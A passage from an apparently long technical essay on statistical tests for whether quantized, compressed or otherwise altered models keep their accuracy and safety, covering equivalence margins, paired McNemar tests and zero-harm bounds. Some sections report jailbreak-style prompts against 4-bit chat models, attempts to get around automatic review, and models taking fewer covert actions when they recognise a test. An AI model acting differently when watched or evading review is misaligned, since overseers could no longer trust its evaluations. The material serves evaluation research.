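The binary feature illustrates the drawback of this caution. The table gives the approximate probability of an equivalence verdict when both models' shares of ones are near 50% and the margin corresponds to a gap of 5 percentage points between those shares.

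| Images per model | True gap | Normal test | Bootstrap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 points | 13% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0 points | 74% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 5 points | 7% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 92% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 0 points | 100% | 100% |

When the true gap is 5 points, every finding of equivalence is false, so the normal test exceeds its nominal 5% error rate at both sample sizes. The bootstrap test stays well below 5%, but with 1,000 images it almost never finds equivalence, because η alone uses up the whole margin.

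### Error rates and power in experiments

In simulations by Chen, Meintanis and Zhu, the normal test also failed when the equivalence margin was large and the samples were small and had several dimensions. They drew 100 points from each of two six-dimensional Gaussians whose distance equaled the margin. With a Gaussian kernel, the test falsely declared equivalence in 10.35% of 2,000 trials. With 300 points from each, the rate was 5.85%.

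The choice of kernel strongly affected the test's power. In another simulation with 100 points, the margin corresponded to a shift of 2.0 in every coordinate, and the true shift was 1.7. The test detected equivalence in 98% of trials with a kernel whose value falls slowly with distance, but in only 14% with the Gaussian kernel.

Liu and Gandy compared their two methods on a related distance, the kernel Stein discrepancy, which replaces one sample with a formula for the model's density. With 200 points and four margins, the normal version gave too many false verdicts near the margin, especially when it was small. The bootstrap version controlled its error rate but had less power.

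The MMD experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One distribution contained only 1s, and the other replaced some of them with 3s. The normal version again made too many false verdicts. The bootstrap version did not, and nearly always recognised two identical distributions as equivalent. These experiments used only 100 repetitions per setting, so a test with a true error rate of 5% could easily show anything from 1% to 9%. The results can therefore reveal a badly inflated error rate, but they cannot confirm that a rate is exactly 5%.

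### A margin chosen from power

Liu and Gandy also propose a rule for choosing θ. The evaluator picks a distance θ′ that the test should recognise as equivalent, and a target power such as 80%. The margin is then

θ = θ′ + η₉₅ + η₈₀

where η₉₅ and η₈₀ are the values that 95% and 80% of the resampled sums fall below. The first covers the test's own allowance for sampling error, and the second leaves enough room for the test to pass at least 80% of the time when the true distance is θ′ or less.

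With θ′ = 0, the rule makes the margin depend entirely on sampling error. In the example where the share of ones is near 50%, the margin would be about 27 points for 100 images per model, 8.6 points for 1,000 and 2.7 points for 10,000. A developer with 100 images could call a model equivalent under a margin that allows the share to fall from 50% to 23%. A developer with a huge sample would have a margin close to zero, and almost any altered model would fail, as in an equality test.

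The rule therefore shows what a sample can resolve, not which changes are harmless. For planning, a developer can first decide what change is acceptable, then use η₉₅ + η₈₀ to check whether the planned number of images is enough. Liu and Gandy say that margins chosen by their rule still need a more intuitive interpretation.

Zhou and colleagues suggest two ways to choose a margin based on its consequences. One is to use the distance between two distributions that users already accept as close enough, such as two photo collections on which the same classifier works well. The other is to add increasing amounts of noise to one distribution and use the distance at the largest amount that is still negligible. However, the same MMD can mean different things for different pairs of distributions. Zhou and colleagues constructed pairs that all had a squared MMD of 0.005, and a test with 50 samples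 could tell some pairs apart more easily than others.

### What a verdict means for KID and FID

Liu and Gandy assume a kernel for which the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. CMMD's Gaussian kernel meets this condition, but KID's cubic kernel does not, so an equivalence verdict based on KID applies only to the first three moments of the embeddings.

A KID margin also limits some changes much more tightly than others. With 2,048 uncorrelated features of variance 1, shifting the mean enough to give an FID of 0.82 produces a KID of about 0.0012, and a developer might choose that KID as the margin. But the standard deviation of every feature would have to fall by 69% to produce the same KID, and the FID would then be about 980. A developer worried about lost diversity needs a separate test for it.

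The square root of FID also obeys the triangle inequality, so an evaluator could build an upper bound for FID the same way. This bound would be very loose, because each sample's distance from its own population includes the bias from thousands of features. In the isotropic example with 50,000 images per model, two samples from one unaltered model have an FID of about 42, and each has an FID of about 21 from its own population. The bound on the true FID would be (√42 + 2√21)², or about 245. If each sample's bias were only 0.6, as in the ImageNet experiments, the bound would still be about 7.

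A tighter FID test needs a debiased estimate with an upper confidence bound. The evaluator could generate many independent pairs of image sets, one set from each model, and extrapolate each pair's FID to an infinite sample. The test would pass if the average of these estimates plus 1.645 standard errors were below the margin. Averaging many independent estimates makes the normal approximation more reasonable, even when the FID is near zero. But the existing proofs for the bias corrections do not cover the two-sample case, so the bound has no proven error rate.

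### A procedure for image models

For a direct comparison of an original image model with an altered one, MMD with a Gaussian kernel is the better choice. The evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Write a list of prompts that represents the claim, and fix the embedding and the kernel, for example those of CMMD.
2. Generate two batches of images from the original model. Blur or distort one of them by increasing amounts, ask people how much damage is acceptable, and use the MMD between the batches at that level as θ.
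3. Estimate η₉₅ + η₈₀ from a pilot batch, and increase the number of images until the sum is below θ.
4. Generate the test images. For each one, draw a prompt at random from the list and use a new seed, separately for each model.
5. Compute the bootstrap upper bound, and declare equivalence only if it is below θ.
6. Repeat the test with a fresh batch from the original model, which should usually pass, and with a model damaged by more than the margin, which should fail.

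Step 2 has no theoretical guarantee because people must judge how much damage is acceptable, and a different kind of damage with the same MMD might be less acceptable. The guarantee for step 5 holds only in the limit of large samples and for one fixed pair of distributions, so it does not give a worst-case error rate for, say, 5,000 images. It also assumes that the images are independent, which would not be true if both models used the same prompts and seeds. Chen, Meintanis and Zhu mention a possible extension to paired samples but do not develop it.

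Suppose the average similarity within each set of images is 0.995. By a rough calculation, with 5,000 images per model, the upper bound for an unchanged model would be about 0.01 to 0.02 on CMMD's scale, so this procedure could rule out only changes larger than that. That may not be strict enough. Human raters could easily tell apart the two versions of Muse, whose CMMDs from the reference images were 0.721 and 0.951. By the triangle inequality, the CMMD between the two versions is at least 0.016, though it could be much larger.

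Faults in a small share of images are even harder to rule out, because the squared MMD is proportional to the square of that share. If an intervention replaced 1% of the images with others whose CMMD from the originals is 1, the overall CMMD would be only 0.0001. An upper bound of 0.02 would be compatible with replacing 14% of the images.

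## Comparing a model with its altered version item by item

An evaluator who marks each output as right or wrong can measure a change much more precisely by giving both models the same prompts and comparing their marks on each one. The uncertainty then depends on how often the two models' marks differ, not on how hard the prompts are. This comparison also tests the claim about individual prompts more directly.

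### Why only disagreements matter

Each of the N prompts falls into one of four groups, whose sizes are a, b, c and d:

| | Altered model right | Altered model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | d | b |
| Original wrong | c | a |

The original's accuracy is (b + d)/N and the altered model's is (c + d)/N, so the drop in accuracy is (b − c)/N. Prompts on which both models get the same mark cancel out.

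To find the variance of this drop, give each prompt a value X of +1 if only the original is right, −1 if only the altered model is right, and 0 otherwise. Let B and C be the population shares of the first two cases. The mean of X is B − C. X² equals 1 whenever the models disagree, so its mean is B + C, the disagreement rate. The variance is the mean of X² minus the square of the mean of X:

variance of X = B + C − (B − C)²

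The last term is negligible when the change is small. With 10% disagreement and a 2-point drop, it is 0.0004, while the first part is 0.1. The standard error of the drop is therefore about √(disagreement rate/N).

In the earlier example, both models succeeded on 80% of 1,000 prompts. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the prompts, and the formula would give the same standard error as before, 1.79 points. But an altered model usually succeeds and fails on mostly the same prompts as the original. If they disagree on 10%, the standard error is 1.0 point, and the 90% interval around a difference of zero shrinks from ±2.9 points to ±1.6. The same two scores now show equivalence within a 2-point margin. To do this, the evaluator has to record which prompts each model got right but doesn't need extra outputs.

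### An exact test for a drop

If accuracy has not changed, each disagreement is as likely to be a gain as a loss. Quinn McNemar based an approximate test on this in 1947. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact one-sided version, which treats each disagreement as a fair coin flip and calculates the probability of at least as many losses as the altered model had. With 12 disagreements, 9 of them losses, the probability is 299/4,096, or about 7%, so the drop is not significant at the 5% level.

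Kübler and colleagues applied the test to several versions of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. The table shows four of their comparisons with the original run.

| Version | Lost | Gained | Disagreement | Drop in accuracy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
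| 8-bit attention and cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | 1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

The 0.79-point drop is 4.2 standard errors from zero. In an unpaired comparison, the standard error would be 0.44 points instead of 0.19, and the same drop would be only 1.8 standard errors from zero. The drop may still be small enough to accept. Its 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the altered version would pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin but not one with a 1-point margin.

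The two 8-bit versions disagree with the original almost equally often, but only one of them lost accuracy. A high disagreement rate is therefore weak evidence of lower accuracy. Some disagreement occurs even when the model is unaltered, because small rounding differences can change its answers. When Kübler and colleagues changed only the hardware or software that ran the model, 2.4% to 2.8% of the marks changed.

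Pooling benchmarks can hide a drop on one of them. Another 8-bit version lost 577 questions and gained 549 overall, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.21). But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it lost 17 and gained only 4. Kübler and colleagues therefore add two tests to the pooled one. The first uses the benchmark with the most significant drop, and the second combines the p-values of all the benchmarks. Both gave p-values of about 0.013 for this model. Flagging a model when any of the three tests is significant could raise the false alarm rate from 5% to as much as 15%, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations.

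They also tried to save computation by leaving out questions on which the models were unlikely to disagree. They ran the original model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions, a little over half, contained 89% of the disagreements for 8-bit attention and 86% for 4-bit weights. This works well for finding damage but makes a preservation claim harder to interpret. A 2-point loss on the full set could appear as nearly 4 points on the shorter one, so the evaluator would have to rescale the margin. The shorter test also misses any damage on the dropped questions.

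### The smallest change a paired test can detect

Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, use the disagreement rate to plan an evaluation. Putting the paired standard error into the usual formula gives a minimum detectable effect of at most

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(disagreement rate/N)

With 500 items, this is 4.0 points at 10% disagreement and 2.8 points at 5%.

Zhuang and colleagues compared four language models with their 4-bit versions on four benchmarks, using 500 questions for each comparison. They did not keep the scores for individual questions, so they had to assume a disagreement rate. The largest change was a drop of 3.2 points for OPT-2.7B on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. They treat it as unresolved because it lies between 2.8 and 4.0 points.

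But the minimum detectable effect refers to the true change, and a smaller observed change can still be significant. At 10% disagreement, an observed change must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 2.8 points, to be significant. The 3.2-point drop would be significant at any disagreement rate below about 13%, but one such result among 16 comparisons could easily be due to chance.

### How often compressed models disagree with their originals

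In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh measured disagreement in 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one benchmark or part of one. The median disagreement rate was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two accuracies were identical, the models still got different questions right.

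In the most extreme case, a compressed model missed 34 of 198 geography questions that the original had answered correctly, and correctly answered 34 others that the original had missed. McNemar's test gives p = 1.0, the weakest possible evidence of a change, yet the 90% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −7 to +7 points. The FP8 version of Llama 3.1 8B also had a high p-value, but its interval extends less than 0.4 points from zero, so only this second result is good evidence that accuracy stayed the same.

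The factor of five depends on the number of questions, so it is not a fixed property of compression. Suppose two models disagree on 12% of questions and have equal true accuracy. With 250 questions, sampling error alone would produce a typical net change of 1.5 points, so the ratio of disagreement to net change would be about 8. With 25,000 questions, the typical net change would be 0.15 points and the ratio about 80. Many of Singh's comparisons cover a single subject within MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, so part of their net change is probably sampling error.

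The small samples also left most comparisons undecided. About 71% showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

### Correcting the sample size for an equivalence test

Singh also calculates how many items a paired equivalence test needs to have 80% power when the true change is zero. With disagreement rate r and margin Δ, the formula is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × r/Δ²

The main example compares two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B that disagree on 17.66% of the questions in GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. For a 2-point margin, the formula gives 2,730 questions. This is the right number for a non-inferiority test, but too low for two one-sided tests:

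1. With 2,730 questions, the standard error is √(0.1766/2,730), or 0.80 points.
2. The 90% interval extends 1.645 × 0.80 = 1.32 points on each side of the estimate.
3. The interval therefore fits inside ±2 points only if the estimate is within 0.68 points of zero, which is 0.84 standard errors.
4. If the true change is zero, the estimate is too high in 20% of evaluations and too low in another 20%, so the test passes in only 60%.

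For 80% power, 1.28 has to replace 0.84, as in the earlier unpaired calculation:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.1766/0.02² ≈ 3,780

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) and *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* both divide the 20% this way when the true difference is zero. All of Singh's sample sizes for equivalence should therefore be about 39% larger. The table shows the correction for a 2-point margin.

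| Benchmark | Median disagreement | Singh's sample size | Corrected sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU (the original models' median accuracy is 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU), but it needs only about a third as many questions. A harder test does not need a larger sample if the original model and its altered version fail on the same questions.

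Singh also states that detecting a change as large as the margin takes more items than showing equivalence. With the correction, detecting the change takes slightly fewer items than showing equivalence, as in the unpaired case.

A few hundred items are often too few even to show non-inferiority. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used 542 tasks and a margin of 3 points. At one model size, a popular 4-bit format was clearly non-inferior, but at two others it narrowly missed the 5% threshold, with adjusted p-values of 0.051. With 542 tasks and no adjustment for multiple tests, a non-inferiority test has 80% power only if the two versions disagree on fewer than about 8% of the tasks.

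### Published claims of equivalence

Singh next audited claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. A search of research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation found 17 claims, 16 of which met the registered criteria. None of the 16 sources had declared a margin in advance or released the item-by-item results behind its claim, although three had released such results for other tasks.

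Five of the claims gave too little information for Singh to assess their sample sizes. Ten of the other 11 used more than enough items for a 2-point margin, so their problem was the missing margin and test rather than a lack of data. A claim with a large enough sample could still fail the test, but Singh does not call any of the claims false.

The corrected formula changes the conclusion about one claim, which comes from the paper that introduced GPTQ. That paper used 1,838 items and did not report a disagreement rate, so Singh estimated one from similar comparisons. Over the middle half of those comparisons, the required number of items ranged from 1,364 to 4,328, so the sample may or may not have been large enough. With the correction, the lower figure rises to about 1,890, which makes the sample too small over the whole range. The other ten claims still have enough items.

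### A ranking that depends on the calibration sample

Pairing removes the variation that comes from giving the models different prompts, but not the randomness in how a model is altered. GPTQ and AWQ both use a small sample of text to decide how to round a model's weights. Singh applied both methods to four models with five random samples each, always giving the two methods the same text, and tested every version on MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on the sample.

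The evidence that the calibration sample matters is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. Depending on the sample, Llama 3.1 8B scored from 4.7 points lower to 1.8 points higher on MMLU with GPTQ than with AWQ. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the paired standard error is about 0.36 points, and the calibration sample must have made a real difference. Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K, where Singh used 1,000 questions and the standard error was well over a point. Those reversals may be due to little more than chance variation in which answers changed.

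A claim about either method therefore needs results from several calibration samples, not just one compressed checkpoint.

Both versions also need the same scoring rule. Singh changed only the program that extracts the final answer from one unaltered model's output, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. The first program had rejected many correct answers because they contained a dollar sign.

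### Refusal in 4-bit chat models

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used paired tests to compare three small chat models with their 4-bit versions. In one setting, the models received harmful requests and the opening of a compliant reply to continue. In the other, they received prompts designed to get around their safety training and wrote the whole reply themselves. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

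Kaya registered the main tests and an equivalence margin of ±5 points before collecting the data for them, but in a private repository rather than a public registry. The study also included an 8-bit version of each model as a control. Rerunning the original model gave identical text, so the control shows how much the labels change when rounding alters the weights very slightly.

In the first setting, with 562 requests, the 8-bit versions changed the labels of 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the replies, but their overall rates of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points. The disagreement rates imply 90% intervals well inside the 5-point margin. The 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B changed 104 labels (18.5%), 52 in each direction, so its overall rate did not move. The 90% interval ran from −3.0 to +3.0 points. Its rate of harmful replies was therefore equivalent within the margin,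 although the number of changed labels alone would have suggested a large effect on safety.

Two other results were clear changes, in opposite directions:

| 4-bit model | Setting | Original rate | 4-bit rate | Change (points), 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Reply already begun | 18.0% | 24.2% | +6.2 (+2.8 to +9.8) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Model begins the reply | 45.0% | 34.8% | −10.3 (−14.0 to −6.2) |

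Averaging over models would have hidden the first change, because the pooled result for all three models was not significant (p = 0.11) in the setting where the reply was already started.

The drop for Llama, an apparent improvement, would pass a non-inferiority test for safety, but it may not mean that the 4-bit model had become better at recognising harm. The model also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, with an interval from 1.4 to 10.0 points. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the model had become more likely to refuse requests because of their style.

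Kaya first noticed the Llama result on 200 development prompts, where the drop was 14.5 points, and then confirmed it on 400 new prompts. Qwen3 4B also seemed to rise by 10.0 points on the development prompts, but on the new ones the rise was 3.8 points and not significant after correction for multiple tests. If Kaya had reported only the development results, both effects would have looked larger than they probably are.

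The equivalence result for Llama depends on the automated judge. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which version had written each reply. The 90% interval for Llama under these labels ran from −9.1 to +10.7 points, too wide to show equivalence. The rise for Qwen2.5 3B was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The judge's results differed from the hand labels partly because many replies stopped at a length limit, and the judge often did not count a reply that had only begun to comply. Pairing makes a comparison more precise, but it does not correct labels that miss the behaviour being measured.

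Kaya shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with random noise to test whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. The resulting changes averaged close to zero, but scaling the real errors up or down scaled the effect. The Q4_K_M format, which also did well in Kadadekar's tests, did not significantly change either rate.

The models in Kaya's main tests always chose the most likely next word. When Kaya sampled the replies with some randomness, two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of the prompts, and the original and 4-bit versions disagreed on 19.4%. Almost all of that disagreement was present without the change to 4-bit. Pairing improves precision less when answers are random, though the evaluator can recover some precision by averaging several answers to each prompt.

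### Pairing images by prompt and seed

An image model's output depends on both the prompt and the noise seed, so an evaluator can pair images by either or both. One example is the model that always succeeds on half of its prompts and 60% of the time on the rest. If the intervention changes nothing and the evaluator uses the same prompts with new seeds, the two images in a pair get different marks 24% of the time, compared with 32% for images paired from unrelated prompts. If the seeds are also the same, the images are identical and the disagreement falls to zero.

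A real intervention falls somewhere between these cases. Shared seeds help most when the altered model produces nearly the same image, and least when it produces a new one, as ESD often did in the SSIM comparison by Hong and colleagues. They don't help with a watermark such as Gaussian Shading, which replaces the starting noise, but evaluators can still use the same prompts. Seeds can also pair items that are not identical. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, pairs 900 puzzles across English and Korean by generating both versions from the same random seeds.

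The same approach works for graded scores, such as the CLIP score. The evaluator subtracts one score from the other for each pair of images and calculates the standard error from the spread of these differences. If each model's scores have standard deviation σ and the correlation between the two models' scores is ρ, the variance of a difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces the number of pairs needed to a tenth of what uncorrelated scores would require. If there are several images per prompt, the evaluator should first average the differences within each prompt.

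FID has no score for a single image, so two models cannot be compared image by image. Pairing the samples by prompt and seed can still make the difference between two FID scores less noisy, because both samples then share some random error. Pairing cannot remove a difference in bias, because each model's average FID depends only on its own images and the reference set. If that difference gives the measured change the wrong sign, as in the isotropic example, pairing makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the sign. KID against photographs is unbiased, so pairing does help there.

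## What a test with no observed harm can show

If neither the original nor the altered model produces a harmful output in a test, both have an observed harm rate of 0%, and a paired comparison has no disagreements to count. Developers often cite such a result as evidence of safety. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a recent example from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which lists a 0.0% rate of attempts to get around an automatic review. What a zero can show depends on the number of independent trials and how rare the harm is.

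### The rule of three

Suppose a model produces a harmful output with probability p on each prompt, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no harm in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, because any model with a higher rate would get a clean result less than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the "rule of three" appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the rule in 1983 for medical studies in which nothing had gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied it to surgeons' reports of operations with no serious blood vessel injuries. The true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations for one report and 12 in 100 for another.

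For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

This bound applies to one model, but a preservation claim compares two. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a similar comparison from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established contrast agent, a substance that makes X-ray images clearer, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%). A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, 12 times the established agent's risk.

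Winkler and colleagues object that this bound ignores what doctors already know. They start from a prior belief that the new agent's risk is 0.15% on average and has a 95% chance of being below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their upper bound is 0.11%, lower than the old agent's risk. But this low bound comes mostly from the prior. Before any patient had received the agent, the distribution they fitted already gave about a two in three chance that the risk was below one in a million. A developer who started from a similar belief about an altered model would be assuming most of the claim of no degradation.

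### A fivefold rise that a clean test would miss

Suppose the original model produces a harmful output on 1 in 10,000 prompts, and an intervention raises this to 5 in 10,000. In a test of 520 prompts, the original would produce no harmful outputs 95% of the time, and the altered model 77% of the time. In about 73% of evaluations, neither model would produce a harmful output. The bound of 0.57% would be correct for the altered model, but it allows a rate 57 times the original's.

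If none of 5,990 prompts produces a harmful output, the upper bound on the harm rate falls to 5 in 10,000. But a model whose rate was still 1 in 10,000 would produce at least one harmful output in 45% of such tests, so a developer who required zero would often reject an unchanged model. A test with more prompts that allows a few harmful outputs is better. If the limit is two in about 12,600 prompts, a model with a rate of 5 in 10,000 still passes only 5% of the time, while an unchanged model passes 87% of the time.

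That test compares the altered model with a fixed limit. Comparing the two models directly would take at least 23,000 prompts per model to detect the rise with 80% power. Reichherzer and colleagues had this problem when comparing the language model Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned to write more secure code. Samples of 2,000 outputs from each typically contained no failures, and the researchers needed a few hundred thousand outputs in total to confirm that the fine-tuned version failed less often.

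### How much evidence a clean result carries

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the evidence in a clean result by its likelihood ratio. This is the probability of a clean result if the harm rate is high, divided by its probability if the rate is low. For a high rate p and a low rate half as large, the ratio is

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ

A ratio near 1 means the result hardly helps distinguish the two rates. The table shows the ratio for 520 clean prompts and how far the result should move someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely. The last column gives the number of clean prompts needed to cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold.

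| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the higher rate after the test | Prompts for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 0.997 | 49.9% | 460,514 |

An evaluator can learn quite a lot about common harms from a small test. If the rate of harm were 1%, an evaluator would expect about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one would favour a lower rate. When the harm is very rare under both rates being compared, an evaluator expects no harmful outputs either way, so seeing none is almost no evidence for one rate over the other.

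Kaur assumes that cost limits a test to 100,000 prompts. Seeing no harm in that many prompts halves the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000, so Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for rarer harms. Larger samples are possible. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) analysed about 700,000 conversations with a single model, and with that many prompts the limit would fall to about 2 in a million. But the paper also says that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Failures that rare can still matter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people ran agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

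Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company that may have a commercial interest in more demanding tests. The formulas are simple enough to check, though, and the figures above are correct.

Kaur's results on statistical power need more qualification. Kaur calculated how often each of eight public test suites would detect that one model's harm rate was half of another's, when the higher rate is 1%. Power ranged from 15% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59% for one of 2,100. Reaching 80% would take 3,679 prompts per model, which matches the standard formula. If the higher rate were 0.1%, it would take about 37,000 prompts per model.

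These figures describe the suites' sizes, not their quality. The smallest, XSTest, is represented here by its 250 harmless prompts, which measure excessive refusal, and the largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test. Kaur's significance test is lenient with small counts. It treats three harms from one model and none from the other as significant, although if the models had equal harm rates, all three would come from the first model one time in eight. An exact test has a power of only about 4% with 250 prompts. With 520 prompts its power is 13%, compared with 23% for Kaur's test. Exact tests are cautious when counts are this small, but these suites are far too small for the comparison by either method.

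### Prompts that repeat each other

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but many test suites contain groups of prompts built from the same template. If each group has m prompts and the results within a group have correlation ρ, a common approximation is to divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. If the ten prompts in each group always gave the same result, there would be only 52 independent trials and the bound would be 5.6%.

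Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewording of a request, with its meaning unchanged, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator therefore has to estimate from the data how correlated the results are for prompts with the same meaning.

The share of answers that are harmful is different from the share of prompts that ever produce a harmful answer, and a bound on one is not a bound on the other. Angell and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful requests. When they took only the model's most likely answer to each, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer.

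### Judge errors at low rates

If a judge flags no outputs, it has raised no false alarms, so only its misses can distort the result. When it does flag outputs, false alarms can matter more than misses. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, a rate of 0.1%. A judge that misses 1% of harmful outputs will usually still find all ten. But if it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, it adds about 100 false alarms, which raises the measured rate to about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

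False alarms also make real changes harder to detect. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and misses 1% of harmful ones, and the true rate of harm doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the measured rate rises only from 1.10% to 1.20%. Detecting the doubling with 80% power would take about 146,000 prompts per model, compared with 18,500 for a perfect judge.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels rare violations. If r is the share of violations that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless items that it flags, then

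true rate = (measured rate − f)/(r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from outputs that people have also labelled. This takes a lot of labelling when harms are rare. In the example with a true rate of 0.1%, an error of 0.05 percentage points in the estimate of f would move the corrected rate to 0.05% or 0.15%. By the rule of three, showing that f is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless outputs with no false alarm.

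When the judge flags nothing, there are no false alarms to correct, so only missed harmful outputs affect the upper bound. The bound becomes 3/(n·r), where n is the number of prompts and r is the share of harmful outputs the judge catches. For 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57% if the judge catches every harmful output, 0.58% if it catches 99% of them, and 2.6% if it catches 22%.

A test that finds no harm puts no bound on the harm rate if its judge cannot detect harm. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the automatic quality check on a company's food-ordering agent. In one batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The language model judging the conversations often recorded such defects, but the check did not use its notes and failed a conversation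 only if the agent stopped working or broke a fixed rule. The defects were mostly ordering mistakes, not grave harms, but a safety test with the same fault would also report zero harms.

### Test prompts and real use

A clean result bounds the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test. Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's tests with de-identified ChatGPT conversations. The test for extremist content, made from prompts that had caused problems before, gave 0.0% for four successive models. In actual use, the rate per 100,000 replies was 0.1 for GPT-5, 2.0 for GPT-5.1, 0.8 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4. Because the test gave zero every time, it could not show whether the rate rose or fell between models. The exact size of each change in actual use is uncertain because the lower rates rest on very few cases.

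To get closer to real use, the OpenAI researchers had the new model write the next reply in past conversations, given only their beginnings. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least half. This method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the usual tests did so in 7. The predicted rates were less reliable. For one kind of deception in GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model.

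Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The model can therefore tell them apart, but this doesn't show that it behaves differently. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments that give more direct evidence. Models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. For this reason, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, treat good behaviour in a test as an optimistic upper limit on safety in use.

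More test prompts would not fix this problem. The problem could even affect a before-and-after comparison in which both models answer the same prompts, because an intervention might change how readily a model recognises a test.

### When searching for failures is worth more

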